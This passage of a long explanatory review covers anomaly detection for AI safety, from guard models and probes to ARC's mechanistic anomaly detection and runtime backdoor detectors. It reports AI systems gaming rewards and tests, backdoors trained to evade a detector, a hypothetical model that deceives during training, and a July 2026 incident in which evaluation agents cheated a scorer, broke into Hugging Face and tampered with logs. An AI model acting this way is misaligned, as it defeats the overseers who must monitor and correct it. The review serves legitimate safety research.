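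Yang and colleagues then retrained the guard model on the flagged prompts, one at a time. It typically reached its best performance on a new attack after two prompts, and its accuracy on ordinary prompts hardly changed.

Several features of the experiment made this easier than it would be in use. The training outliers were also jailbreaks, so the test attacks were not entirely new. The ordinary training prompts were all under 100 characters, while some attacks wrap a request in a long template, so length alone may have been enough to detect many of them. The retraining also used only actual attacks. One of the ten attacks translates a harmful request into Zulu. A detector that flags Zulu would also flag a harmless question in Zulu, and retraining on that question as an attack would teach the guard model to block Zulu speakers. Someone therefore has to check the flagged prompts before the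 guard model is retrained on them.

### What developers use

Published monitoring systems from AI companies rely mainly on trained classifiers. Meta's Llama Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard are language models trained to judge conversations. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are trained on synthetic examples generated from a written list of rules. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes activation probes for Google's models. These small classifiers take less compute because they are trained on activations that the main model computes anyway. Bai and colleagues' linear classifier with ten harmful examples was an early probe of this kind. None of these systems measures distance from a reference set, although companies don't disclose everything they run.

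Like T3, trained probes can learn the style of a conversation instead of the harm in it. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) studies attacks that hide instructions in material an assistant reads, such as an email. A standard probe caught nearly all the plain-text attacks, but it also flagged a median of 80% of "clean twins", which are the same conversations without the attack. Training on such twins and on harmless look-alikes reduced this to 17%. In applications that the probe had not seen in training, training on the twins cut the rate from 57% to 22%. The remedy was better labelled data, which a novelty score cannot use because it learns only from the reference set.

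Novelty checks might also help supervise the probes themselves. When a developer updates a language model, an old probe's false-alarm rate can change sharply while its AUROC stays almost the same. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) compares two ways to detect this. A general check for changes in the activations caught most damaging updates but also flagged about half of the harmless ones. Counting the probe's false alarms on a trusted set of harmless prompts, which measures the problem directly, also caught most damaging updates.

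### Ten failures in a million requests

Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, ten of which lead to serious failures of a kind its developers did not foresee. A monitor that matched the headline result of Feng and colleagues, catching 45% of failures at a 1% false alarm rate, would flag four or five of the ten along with about 10,000 harmless requests. About one alert in 2,200 would be real. Checking every alert would take more than 330 hours at two minutes each.

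The guard model alone would catch about four of the ten with the same number of false alarms. Adding the novelty scores therefore catches on average less than one more failure per million requests, with no increase in false alarms, provided that the harmless requests resemble the reference set. If one request in a hundred were as unfamiliar as the Swahili conversations, the monitor with the Mahalanobis distance would flag nearly all of those too, raising false alarms from 10,000 to almost 20,000.

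For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 220,000. MOOD can't measure a rate that low with 2,160 safe conversations, and its results at a 0.5% false-alarm rate suggest that novelty scores help less as the threshold gets stricter.

The usefulness of the alerts therefore depends heavily on what a developer can do with them. Blocking all 10,000 flagged requests would annoy many people for each failure prevented. Sending them to a slower, more capable monitor is less disruptive, but that monitor has to recognise a failure that nobody described to it. If it misses the same kinds of failure as the guard model, it will dismiss the cases that the novelty score found.

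Another approach is to examine behaviour in groups instead of judging each request separately. *Hodoscope* (2026) summarises the individual actions of AI agents, places similar summaries close together on a map, and highlights clusters of behaviour that are much more common in one group of agents than in others, which a person then reviews. This works better for reviewing records after the fact than for stopping harmful actions as they happen. Its developers used it on Commit0, a programming benchmark, and discovered that agents could recover the correct code from the project's version history, which had inflated the scores of five models.

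## Unusual inputs versus unusual reasons for behaviour

The Swahili conversations that Feng and colleagues tested were unusual but harmless. Systems also do harmful things in situations they have encountered many times before. Some safety researchers therefore look for unusual behaviour, or unusual internal causes of it, and pay less attention to the input.

### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

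*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) turned this idea into a test for reinforcement learning, where a system learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) by collecting rewards. This can go wrong when the reward only approximates what the designers want. In one of the paper's simulations, a policy controls a car merging onto a motorway. The designers want short journeys but reward high average speed. Small networks learn to merge, which slows the other cars a little. Larger networks learn to stop the car before it merges, which leaves its passengers stuck but keeps the average speed high because the many cars already on the motorway don't slow down. The traffic is normal when the car stops, so a detector that checked only the input would find nothing unusual to flag.

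With four of the nine flawed rewards that Pan and colleagues studied, the bad behaviour appeared suddenly as the network grew or gained other advantages. Because tests on smaller networks gave little warning, the researchers proposed an anomaly detection task called Polynomaly. They trained policies of many sizes, and one researcher labelled each policy acceptable or problematic by its true reward, leaving out unclear cases. A detector gets one trusted policy, whose behaviour people have checked, and has to rank the others by how suspicious they are.

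Their detectors run the unknown policy and, at regular steps, compute what the trusted policy would have done in the same situation. One measure of the gap between the two sets of action probabilities, p and q, is the Hellinger distance, which they define as

H = ½ · Σ (√p − √q)²

The distance between the trusted policy and the unknown one is 0 if they agree and 1 if they never choose the same action. In one epidemic simulation, for example, a policy can tighten, keep or loosen restrictions. If the trusted policy gives these actions probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 and the unknown one gives them 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the distance is 0.33. The detector then takes either the average distance over the run or the range, which is the largest distance minus the smallest.

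| Simulation and flaw in the reward | Policies | Problematic | AUROC, average | AUROC, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 10 | 7 | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, speed measured only near the merge | 16 | 9 | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, speed in place of journey time | 23 | 7 | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 | 9 | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, political cost ignored | 13 | 6 | 59.5% | 88.1% |

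Neither detector worked everywhere, and the samples are tiny. The first row compares seven problematic policies with three acceptable ones, or 21 pairs, so ranking one more pair correctly would add almost five points. The trusted policy is also only moderately good. A much better policy would act differently from it too, so a large distance could mean either improvement or cheating.

### The diamond and the cameras

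Comparing actions doesn't help if the outcome looks the same either way. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works mainly on AI safety theory, described this problem in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.

His example is a diamond in a vault, watched by cameras, and a model that predicts very accurately what the cameras will show over the next hour. If a robber swaps the diamond for a perfect fake between two frames of video, the model predicts the same picture as when the diamond is safe. But the calculation behind the prediction should differ, because the picture normally stays the same when light reflects off an unchanging object, whereas after the theft it does so because the robber built something to match.

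Christiano proposes collecting cases in which the diamond really did stay put, finding an explanation of why the model predicts a steady picture in those cases, and checking whether that explanation also accounts for its prediction on a new input. The explanation doesn't have to be understandable to people, and *A gentle introduction to mechanistic anomaly detection* (Jenner, 2024) compares the idea to mechanistic interpretability, the effort to work out what a network's parts do, without that requirement.

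In the formal version, f is a number computed from the model's output, such as the probability it gives to the diamond appearing on camera, and D is the set of trusted cases, where f averages E[f]. For a new input x*, the question is how much of the deviation

f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the reasons that make f vary on D. Suppose the probability averages 0.60 on the trusted cases and depends on whether the door is locked. On a new input it is 0.95. If the locked door accounts for 0.10 of the 0.35 increase, the other 0.25 comes from something new, perhaps a screen in front of the camera.

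Christiano contrasts mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for inputs that the model handles differently, with ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for inputs that seem to come from a different source. A model may handle an ordinary input abnormally or a very strange one normally. *MAD Agenda*, an outside researcher's proposal for work on the problem, also warns against confusing mechanistic anomaly detection with detecting off-distribution inputs.

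Safety researchers are most interested in models that behave well in training only because they expect to gain from it. Christiano imagines a video predictor that wants to produce paperclips. During training it predicts accurately in order to survive, and after deployment it gives false predictions to help a robot rebellion. Both behaviours use the same knowledge of the world, but he hopes that different mechanisms produce them. If so, developers could detect the switch, shut the system down and retrain it on the flagged case, unless that first failure was already a catastrophe. Filan (2023) discussed this hope at length with Christiano's collaborator Mark Xu in an interview about detecting bad behaviour without knowing what it looks like.

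### Which reasons count as normal

A real model would probably have many reasons for predicting the diamond's picture, and some trusted cases might include tampering that nobody noticed. Christiano deals with this by choosing a small number ε, larger than the share of bad cases that could have slipped in. Any set of reasons that explains at least 1 − ε of the trusted cases is a candidate for the complete set of good reasons. A new prediction passes only if every candidate set explains it. With ε at 0.1% and some invented shares, the rule works like this:

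| Why the diamond appears on camera | Share of trusted cases | Can a candidate set omit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 99.00% | No |
| A guard stops the thief | 0.95% | No |
| The AI system traps the thief in a new way | 0.04% | Yes |
| Someone tampers with the camera | 0.01% | Yes |

The rule flags tampering, as intended, but it also flags the new trap. Christiano calls this a severe problem because people want an advanced system to find solutions they hadn't thought of, and the detector would flag a clever defence just as it would a fake picture. These false alarms are the counterpart of those on Swahili.

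He suggests that a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond, might solve the problem. If the diamond is safe, for whatever reason, that makes both the camera and the plate read normally, whereas a thief has to fake each reading separately. A detector could therefore check whether the readings agree because of the same kind of shared cause as in the trusted cases. In 2022 ARC had mostly set this idea aside until it had a better account of what an explanation is.

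### Alice and Bob

While ARC worked on theory, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested existing detectors on a small version of the problem. In 2023 its researchers fine-tuned "quirky" language models, which answer as accurately as they can when a question mentions Alice but apply a fixed, unreliable rule when it mentions Bob. The rule is sometimes right, so the same answer can come from knowledge or from the rule, much as the same picture can come from a real diamond or a fake.

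The detector's reference set contains only trusted examples, Alice's answers to easy questions, while the test mixes Alice's and Bob's answers to hard ones. An early method averaged an AUROC of 95%, but a detector could succeed just by noticing that the word "Alice" was missing from the input. The researchers therefore made up 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. Four Alice-like names appear in the trusted data, and the test uses twelve others of each kind. With these names, detection using the Mahalanobis distance got worse or no better on every task except modular addition, and much worse on many.

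*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) reports the full set of tests on two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The trusted examples come from the easiest quarter of the questions, and the test examples come from the hardest quarter.

Some of their detectors use the model's plain activations. Others use attribution, which estimates how much each part of the network contributes to choosing "yes" over "no" and is closer to Christiano's idea of a reason. A related method, probe shift, estimates how strongly changes inside the network would affect a small classifier that predicts the model's answers. Another detector uses a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the activations as features that are each rarely active, then counts the active features that never appeared in the trusted data. Another uses a normalising flow, the same type of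 model as Glow, to transform the activations into a simpler distribution.

Most of these detectors then apply an old outlier score. One is the Mahalanobis distance from the trusted average, a kind of score that Lee and colleagues used for images in 2018. Another is the local outlier factor, which measures how much emptier a point's surroundings are than those of its neighbours. These scores are online, meaning they need only the trusted data, whereas offline scores also use the unlabelled test data. The best offline score, quantum entropy, finds the direction in which the test data vary most beyond what is normal, and combines the distance along it with the Mahalanobis distance.

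| Features and score | Setting | AUROC, Mistral | AUROC, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, quantum entropy | Offline | 93.6% | 79.1% |
| Activations, Mahalanobis | Online | 81.6% | 74.1% |
| Activations, local outlier factor | Online | 84.6% | 76.2% |
| Attribution, Mahalanobis | Online | 82.7% | 63.9% |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | Online | 85.0% | 73.0% |
| Probe shift, local outlier factor | Online | 85.2% | 73.7% |
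| Sparse autoencoder, new features | Online | not reported | 73.7% |
| Normalising flow, Mahalanobis | Online | not reported | 73.7% |

Part of quantum entropy's lead probably comes from the test design. Bob always uses the same rule, so the test data contain many copies of one anomaly. That advantage would help a developer who collects odd cases over time, but it wouldn't help against a failure that matters the first time it happens.

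Attribution features, which should reveal the reasons for a model's behaviour, did not consistently beat plain activations. With the online scores, attribution did slightly better than activations on Mistral and worse on Llama. The results of the autoencoder's count and the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.99 across tasks and layers, so the two detectors were apparently picking up the same differences. Attribution worked modestly in some cases where activations were no better than chance, but combining the two brought no improvement. In preliminary experiments, Johnston and colleagues also tried the simplified relative distance of Bai and colleagues, which did poorly compared with the plain Mahalanobis distance.

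One result does support the original idea. On Mistral, quantum entropy reached 92.6% on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer and 96.4% where they differ, so the detector was picking up something other than wrong answers.

Detection performance varied widely between tasks. Detectors for Llama averaged between 89% and 97% on arithmetic, but between 42% and 53% on the five other tasks. On three of those five, Llama had not learned to answer differently as Bob, so there was nothing to detect. It had learned Bob's behaviour on the other two, questions about city populations and judging sentiment, yet detectors still averaged only 49% and 53%. In a follow-up, EleutherAI researchers called such results discouraging and put the work aside until they had a substantially new approach. These poor results came from the more capable of the two models, whereas Bai and colleagues had found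 detection easier in larger models, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

The group also returned to images, where the Mahalanobis distance detected adversarial pictures with an AUROC of about 80% on a standard classifier but did no better than chance on one trained to resist them.

### Doubts about the programme

Anomaly detection of this kind assumes that the model's normal reasons are the right ones. A model trained on camera pictures might instead learn to predict what a person watching the cameras would believe, without representing the diamond at all. Tampering would then leave the reasons for its predictions unchanged. Jenner accepts that this is an important problem. Where people can check cases with enough effort, he suggests building a trusted set broad enough that developers can reasonably flag everything outside it. This would return to out-of-distribution detection,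 and the burden of false alarms would depend on how broad the set is.

In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi (2025), who spent a little over a year as a theoretical researcher at ARC, doubts that anyone can distinguish bad anomalies from good ones. If a robber attacks with a swarm of nanobots and the AI system guarding a diamond builds its own swarm to fight them off, the diamond is safe for a reason that never occurred in the trusted cases. He expects much smaller novelties, such as a new type of drill, to cause false alarms too, although he says that some of his colleagues disagreed.

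His other argument concerns a model that turns on its developers. It behaves well in training because that serves its long-term aims, and later attacks for the same reason. If "reason" is defined broadly, the model is acting for its usual reason throughout. A definition narrow enough to distinguish the attack from the good behaviour may also treat many harmless actions as having different reasons. Jenner raises the same concern, and answers that a good explanation would also have to cover why the model thinks an action serves its goals, including whether it believes it could now succeed.

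ARC's answer to the nanobots relied on tampering being fragile. The idea was to delete half of the AI system's actions from a plan and predict the result. If the plan was an honest defence, the diamond may disappear, but the sensors will all show that it has gone. If the plan was to fake the readings, one camera may show the diamond while another shows an empty vault. Matolcsi finds this clever but points to cases where it fails. The system might hire people to do the tampering, and then half a plan could lead to complete tampering or none. Or the robber might be the one tampering while the system protects the cameras. Deleting half of the system's actions would then leave some cameras unprotected, and an honest defence would look like tampering. He is more worried by the lack of any algorithm, even in outline, than by any of these objections.

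The programme's researchers now largely agree on that last point. One ARC researcher's 2026 overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional ingredient. It reports that nobody has yet stated the hope as a mathematically well-defined conjecture, and that ARC has mostly set the work aside while it studies why models perform well.

Christiano returned as ARC's executive director in 2026 and gives the organisation about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI overtakes its work. The plan in *Returning to ARC* depends on two assumptions: that everything a network does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely, and that such explanations are practical to find, which he gives less than a 50% chance. He still believes these explanations would let developers train models on the causes of good outcomes instead of on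 appearances, but ARC has spent little time on that recently because finding explanations at all is probably the bottleneck.

### Runtime scores

Other researchers have built detectors without a theory of reasons. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, measure how a model's activations change from each layer to the next. They assume the changes are smooth for normal inputs and jump when something diverts the model. They record the average and spread of each change on 200 clean examples, compute for each layer a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between activations, and combine the layers' scores with a second Mahalanobis distance. The check runs before the model generates its first word.

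They tested it on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, against three threats: backdoors (behaviours planted in training that a hidden trigger sets off), jailbreaks, and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the model reads). On two of the models, the detector missed fewer than 1% of backdoor-triggering inputs on average. It caught 92% to 100% of one family of role-play jailbreaks and all prompt injections written as ordinary text. In a coding assistant, it caught 43% to 100% of injected code, depending on the model.

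The detector also raised many false alarms, flagging between 12% and 16% of clean inputs in the backdoor tests. Its reference set of clean examples has to match the intended use, because a set of general instructions did not work for email or code.

This detector mixes the two kinds of anomaly. Min and colleagues found that jailbreaks stood out most in the early layers, which they attribute to unusual patterns of words, so the score for jailbreaks mainly reflects an unusual input. Backdoors stood out in the middle or late layers, where the model forms its output, so their score is closer to reflecting an unusual reason for the behaviour.

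Two of the 56 backdoored models gave the planted response even to clean inputs, so the reference set itself contained the bad behaviour. For these two models, about 77% of triggered inputs got past the detector. Min and colleagues left both out of their main averages because the method assumes that the backdoor is dormant in normal use.

They also trained backdoors to keep the detector's score low. With moderate training pressure, the detector still caught every triggered input. With the strongest pressure, it missed 76.5% of them for one of the three attacks and 16.5% and 4% for the other two. Pan and colleagues had warned in 2022 that a policy trained against an anomaly detector would learn to evade it.

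### Anomalies among agents

Many systems now consist of several language models that pass work to one another, and a mistake by one can spread to the rest. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 detectors on records of such systems trying to solve escape rooms built from small problems in maths, code, planning and tool use. Each problem has a known answer, so a program can label every action as right or wrong. The benchmark has 17,180 labelled actions from five language models, and about a fifth of them are wrong.

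| What the detector learns from | Best AUROC |
|---|---|
| No labels | about 60% |
| Correct actions only | 70% |
| A few labelled errors (5% of them) | 80% |
| Full labels | 88% |

Training only on correct actions, which is equivalent to using a novelty score, performed far worse than full supervision. But the supervised detectors trained on four-fifths of the same collection of actions, so the 88% should hold only if future errors resemble the labelled ones.

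"Anomaly" here means an error, and one error in five actions is not rare, which may partly explain why detection was difficult. Ma and colleagues also found that mistakes that caused a puzzle to fail often looked plausible on their own, which made them harder to detect without labels than harmless mistakes. Errors in choosing the order of puzzles, which depends on planning far ahead, were the hardest to detect, with an average AUROC of 51%. Detectors were also more likely to miss the first error in a chain than an error that occurred alone.

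### How the July 2026 intrusion came to light

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a multi-day hack that the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. According to Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the board between 7 and 13 July. They found a general way to cheat on ExploitGym, the test they had been given, within four hours and then worked for days on tricking its scorer.

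Anomaly detection helped expose the break-in at Hugging Face, but it worked on the company's activity records. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that its pipeline uses a language model to separate real signals from daily noise in security data. The connection between several signals flagged the intrusion. Investigators then used other language models to reconstruct what the attackers had done from more than 17,000 recorded events.

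OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* has a section on how the company detected and investigated the unexpected behaviour. Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face* cites a Reuters headline of 24 July reporting that, according to sources, OpenAI did not notice for a week.

The agents started from an evaluation task their developers had chosen, so a novelty score on that task would probably have flagged little. Comparing the agents with one another might not have helped much either, because so many of them used the board. A useful reference set would have had to come from elsewhere, such as earlier runs in which agents had no contact. The records would also need protection, because Greenblatt reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs as part of their attempts to fool the scorer. A monitor that relied on altered logs would be like someone watching the diamond through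 a camera the thief controls.

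## Benchmarks, research agendas and careers that came out of the field

Several people who built the early image detectors now test or protect language models. Their papers, homepages and interviews partly support the view that the field's main contribution was these researchers and their way of building tests, and that the detection scores mattered less. But some of them never stopped working on outlier detection, and at least one had chosen AI safety before he took it up.

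### Anomaly detection in the 2021 agenda

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, is the fullest account of what safety researchers still wanted from the field. It updates the 2016 list of safety problems by Amodei and colleagues, and two of its four authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, also worked on that list. It groups problems under robustness, monitoring, alignment and "systemic safety", which covers the security and decision-making of the institutions around a model. Anomaly detection is the first problem listed under monitoring.

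Hendrycks and colleagues draw a comparison with organisations that run dangerous systems but rarely have a catastrophe, such as those operating nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They cite a 2018 paper by Thomas Dietterich, who had worked with Hendrycks on outlier exposure and ImageNet-C. In such an organisation a detector warns the operators, so it has to catch most hazards while raising few false alarms, or the operators get used to ignoring it.

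They also wanted detectors to catch misuse. People who misuse AI systems have reason to invent new methods, because familiar ones are easier to block. A detector that detected a new method could switch the system to a safe fallback and alert a person. Detectors might also help spot a model that deceives the people whose approval it was trained to win. So by 2021, detectors were already meant to catch strange behaviour as well as strange inputs.

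The paper called for researchers to find features that separate kinds of anomaly nobody has seen before, which the authors considered the central difficulty. One symptom was that detectors for large images still could not reliably flag random noise. The paper also called for detectors that work on real problems such as network intrusion, malware and biosafety, suggest how an anomaly arose, and help sort harmless oddities from dangerous ones.

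An appendix rates twelve problems from one to three for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Anomaly detection is the only one with a three for both importance and tractability, and the only one the paper links to all five kinds of hazard it considers, from rare events to deliberate deception. A three for tractability meant that a large research effort would pay off and there was "obvious low-hanging fruit". Hendrycks had co-written the field's standard baseline, so he was partly rating his own subject. The paper calls the ratings a rough sketch.

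The rating for tractability now looks too high. Pretraining improved the features, but when Feng and colleagues added novelty scores to a guard model, it still missed three in five unfamiliar failures. When it used the distance score, it also flagged nearly every harmless conversation in Swahili, so the sorting problem remains open. The best match to the request for real-world detectors may be the system Hugging Face used in July 2026 to find an attack in its security data, which relied on a general-purpose language model.

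### Courses, grants and competitions

The 2021 paper concludes that, whichever problems prove most essential, success depends on "having a large and capable research community". Hendrycks now directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that has tried to build one. He and Mantas Mazeika, who had also worked on outlier exposure, helped to create a course on machine learning safety. Hendrycks later wrote a textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, and the Center runs a course with nearly the same name. Students on that course received an early copy of *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), the Center's study of safety benchmarks. Its first author, Richard Ren, is not the Jie Ren who worked on likelihood ratios and the relative Mahalanobis distance.

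Public agencies were still funding out-of-distribution (OOD) detection by name in 2023. Sharon Li, who co-wrote the ODIN and energy papers, lists funding from the US Office of Naval Research that June "to support OOD detection research" on her University of Wisconsin–Madison homepage. She also lists a US Air Force award for learning "in the open world" and a National Science Foundation award for learning "in the wild". The first author of the 2025 critique is a different Li, Yucen Lily Li.

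The subject later widened to include chat models, as a 2025 project shows. In *Foundations of Safety-Aware Learning in the Wild*, slides for a National Science Foundation workshop, Li and Zhu (2025) start with a driving system that labels an unknown object a billboard with 95% confidence. They then discuss chat models that misread pictures unlike their training data, and propose methods that keep learning from data collected after deployment.

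Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, supports Li's work on confidence guarantees for language models, which uses conformal prediction. This technique uses trusted examples to set a threshold that keeps the system's error rate below a chosen level. The standard guarantee assumes that new inputs resemble those examples, which is what OOD detection was meant to check.

Competitions moved further from out-of-distribution and anomaly detection. Hendrycks and colleagues had suggested contests in which researchers take turns as attackers, who hide bad behaviour in a model, and auditors, who look for it. In a 2024 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks*, Hendrycks described a contest in which several hundred people tried to jailbreak 25 models for cash prizes. Three of the models had circuit breakers, a defence that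 his group had helped to develop. This method trains a model so that the internal representations associated with harmful output collapse into nonsense.

Most of the other models failed quickly. After about three days and perhaps 20,000 attempts, nobody had broken the protected models, though Hendrycks said he would not be surprised if someone did the next day. The contest also allowed only single prompts, not long conversations. A circuit breaker does part of what the 2021 agenda proposed, since it stops the system when something goes wrong. But developers build it from examples of harm, so it is closer to a guard model than to a novelty score.

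### Researchers who kept the subject

Li's career is the best evidence that the people were not the only thing that mattered. She told L&S Magazine, a University of Wisconsin publication, in 2024 that teaching AI to know what it doesn't know "has been the central theme of my research". When she and her collaborators presented their first detectors, some researchers openly questioned whether the problem was worth solving. The magazine credits later work with cutting the error rate on a simple image task from 50% to under 5%. That is believable for far-OOD images, but the best detector on the NINCO benchmark in 2023 still missed about 30% of the outliers.

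The MIT Technology Review article *Sharon Li* reports that Google set up a team to put OOD detection into its products. If so, the method itself found commercial use, although outsiders can't easily tell how much Google uses it.

Li also said that methods for image classifiers can't simply be moved to language models, partly because companies keep the training data secret. Her group instead adapted an idea from those methods. *HaloScope* (2024), by Xuefeng Du, Li and a colleague, starts with a large set of unchecked answers from a language model. It factorises the activations to find a few directions that account for much of the variation among the answers. It then uses each answer's position along these directions to guess whether the answer is true or hallucinated, and trains a two-way classifier on the guesses.

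The approach is closely related to the group's earlier work on outliers. *Teach AI What It Doesn’t Know*, a summary of a 2026 talk, includes SAL, a method that uses a similar analysis of gradients to pick likely outliers out of unlabelled data. It then covers HaloScope and VLMGuard, which looks for malicious prompts to models that accept pictures. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) likewise gives HaloScope a chapter in a longer treatment of unfamiliar inputs. An old difficulty remains, as Du and Li leave open how to make the classifier work when the unlabelled answers differ from those it is used on.

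Jie Ren's later work reused detection ideas even more directly. Ren led the development of the relative Mahalanobis distance in 2021, and the 2022 study of selective generation applied it to summaries and translations. Dietterich also stayed with the subject, and in 2022 he and Guyer proposed the familiarity hypothesis to explain why the image detectors work.

### One paper with two kinds of inheritance

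Stanislav Fort says he worked at Google Brain, interned at DeepMind, where his work included OOD robustness, worked on the assistant Claude at Anthropic, led Stability AI's language model team, and worked at Google DeepMind.

Anthropic's 2022 paper on its early assistant lists its authors' contributions, so one of these moves can be traced. Fort, one of the 31 authors, did the research on OOD detection and outlier exposure, which used a simplified form of the distance score he had helped develop the year before.

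Another author, Saurav Kadavath, had worked with Hendrycks and Mazeika in 2019 on training methods for robustness and uncertainty. He had also helped build ImageNet-R and MATH, a set of mathematics problems now often used to test language models. At Anthropic he ran most of the language evaluations and studied how to mix helpful and harmless training data. Unlike Fort, who contributed a detection method, Kadavath drew on general experience with experiments and tests.

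Anthropic's interest in unfamiliar inputs did not begin with either of them. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who had put the problem on the 2016 list, also co-wrote the paper. Fort's arrival probably explains only why the experiment used that particular score.

Fort's interest then shifted towards adversarial attacks. DBLP, a database of computer science papers, lists his January 2022 paper on the adversarial vulnerability of strong near-OOD detectors, the kind he had promoted in 2021. Most of his papers from 2024 to 2026 concern adversarial robustness, according to ML Anthology's *Fort, Stanislav*. He wrote one of them, *Ensemble Everything Everywhere*, with Balaji Lakshminarayanan, who had introduced deep ensembles. It uses the general idea of an ensemble for a different purpose, combining predictions made at several scales to resist adversarial images.

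### Researchers who moved on

Kimin Lee, first author of the Mahalanobis paper, mostly moved away from OOD detection. KAIST's *Researcher Page* lists Lee's research areas as reinforcement learning from human feedback and two other branches of reinforcement learning. Lee's 2021 papers on DBLP include one on teaching robots skills from human preferences and another that uses a "pessimistic Q-ensemble", a group of networks that make deliberately cautious estimates of how good an action is. Caution about poorly known actions is related to OOD detection, but this method does not use the Mahalanobis distance. By 2025, Lee's papers, as listed on *Kimin Lee*, included one on language models that become misaligned when developers fine-tune them to act as agents.

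Hendrycks and Mazeika moved from detecting unusual inputs to measuring what models can do and how they fail. Both worked on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many academic and professional subjects that became one of the most cited benchmarks for language models. Mazeika later led HarmBench, which tests whether attacks can make a model help with behaviours that break laws or norms. Unlike outlier exposure, which was meant to catch outliers that nobody had listed, HarmBench needs a list of harms written in advance.

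Descriptions of Hendrycks's work reflect the change. On an earlier version of his homepage, Hendrycks listed the "out-of-distribution detection baseline" among his three main contributions. A *Community Perspective* profile from AI2050, the fellowship programme that funds him, instead features representation engineering, which finds and alters the activations linked to concepts such as harm. It also describes a test of whether models can guide someone through laboratory work on viruses.

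Detection research probably did not draw Hendrycks into safety. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he wrote his first paper, on a component of neural networks called GELU, "before I get into the safety stuff", to show that he could do research. The detection baseline came later in 2016. The field let someone already interested in safety run experiments. He traces his research habits to computer vision as a whole, because image tasks were then the main way to measure progress in deep learning and researchers cared most about the score.

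These careers are also a selected sample. Hundreds of people wrote papers on detection, and those who became well known are the easiest to follow. Much of machine learning moved to language models after 2020, so someone who had spent 2018 on translation or image generation would probably have moved too. Showing that detection made a difference would require comparing its researchers with similar people from other parts of computer vision, and nobody named here offers such a comparison. The careers described here show only that particular people took a few methods with them.

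### Building a test from the questions that models fail

The practice of choosing test items that existing models get wrong clearly carried over to language models. ImageNet-A kept only photographs that existing networks misclassified, and ImageNet-O kept only outliers that a network labelled with high confidence. Hendrycks applied the same rule to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of expert questions for language models that he was about to announce when he spoke to The Cognitive Revolution. Anyone with deep knowledge of a subject could submit questions for a share of prizes worth between $500,000 and $1 million. Questions were accepted only if they were hard for both current models and other experts.

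He also wanted more questions than GPQA, a similar test with about 500, where he estimated that scores vary by chance by about five points either way. That is close to the calculated 95% margin of error, which is about 4.4 points for a model that gets half of 500 questions right. Part of the new test would stay private to catch companies that trained on the public questions.

As with photographs, the filter makes a score on the exam a poor guide to how often a model errs on ordinary questions. The technique is not unique to OOD research. Ren and colleagues group ImageNet-A with ANLI, a language benchmark whose builders also kept the examples that fooled the best models of the time.

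### Tests that mostly track capability

*Safetywashing* deals with a problem that affects many of these benchmarks. A test labeled "safety" may measure little more than how capable a model is. A company could then train a larger model and advertise its higher score as progress on safety.

To see which safety tests track general capabilities, Ren and colleagues gave 26 chat models twelve ordinary benchmarks, including MMLU and MATH. They used principal component analysis to find the combination of scores on which the models differed most, and called each model's value on that combination its capabilities score. This score accounted for 71% of the variation in the benchmark results. They computed the rank correlation between the capabilities score and each safety test, which is 100% if both put the models in the same order. For image classifiers, they used accuracy on ImageNet as the capabilities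 score, and for calibration, accuracy on the dataset used to test it.

They treated correlations below 40% as low. In the table, every test is arranged so that a higher score means a safer model.

| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Accuracy on photographs that fooled earlier networks | 97.9% |
| Brier score, language models | Calibration and accuracy together | 95.5% |
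| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral judgements | 82.2% |
| Calibration error, language models | Gap between confidence and accuracy | 20.1% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing disguised harmful requests from HarmBench | −31.4% |
| Adversarial images | Accuracy when an attacker alters the image | −41.8% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical conduct in text adventure games | −49.9% |

Hendrycks or Mazeika had worked on each of ImageNet-A, ETHICS, HarmBench and MACHIAVELLI, so the study's criticism applies to some of their own tests but not others. Its jailbreak results suggest that more capable models were, if anything, easier to break. A low correlation with capabilities only means that a test isn't a capability test under another name, and as the study points out, that doesn't make the test good.

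The two calibration results differ because the Brier score adds two quantities. Let a(c) be the share of correct answers among those that a model gives with confidence c. Then

Brier score = average of (a(c) − c)² + average of a(c) · (1 − a(c))

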